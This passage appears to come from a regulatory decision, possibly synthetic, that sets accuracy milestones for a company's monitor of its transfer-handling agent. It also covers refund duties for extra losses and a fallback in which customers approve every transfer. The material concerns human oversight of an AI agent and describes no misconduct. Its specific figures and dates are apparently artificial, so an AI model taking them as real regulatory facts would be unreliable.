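- The monitor reaches 94 percent by 31 May, 96 percent by 31 August and 98 percent by 30 November, as measured by the independent tester.

Compared with full compliance, the exemption allows about €6,000 a month in extra losses, or €54,000 over nine months, and the company has to refund them. If it misses a milestone, it has 14 days to explain why and propose a new approach. If the regulator is not satisfied, customers will have to approve every transfer, as in the first decision. The same restriction begins automatically on 1 December unless the monitor has reached 98 percent or the company has won a new exemption. If a competitor reaches 98 percent in July, the company has 60 days to obtain the competitor's method or show why it does not work on its own agent.
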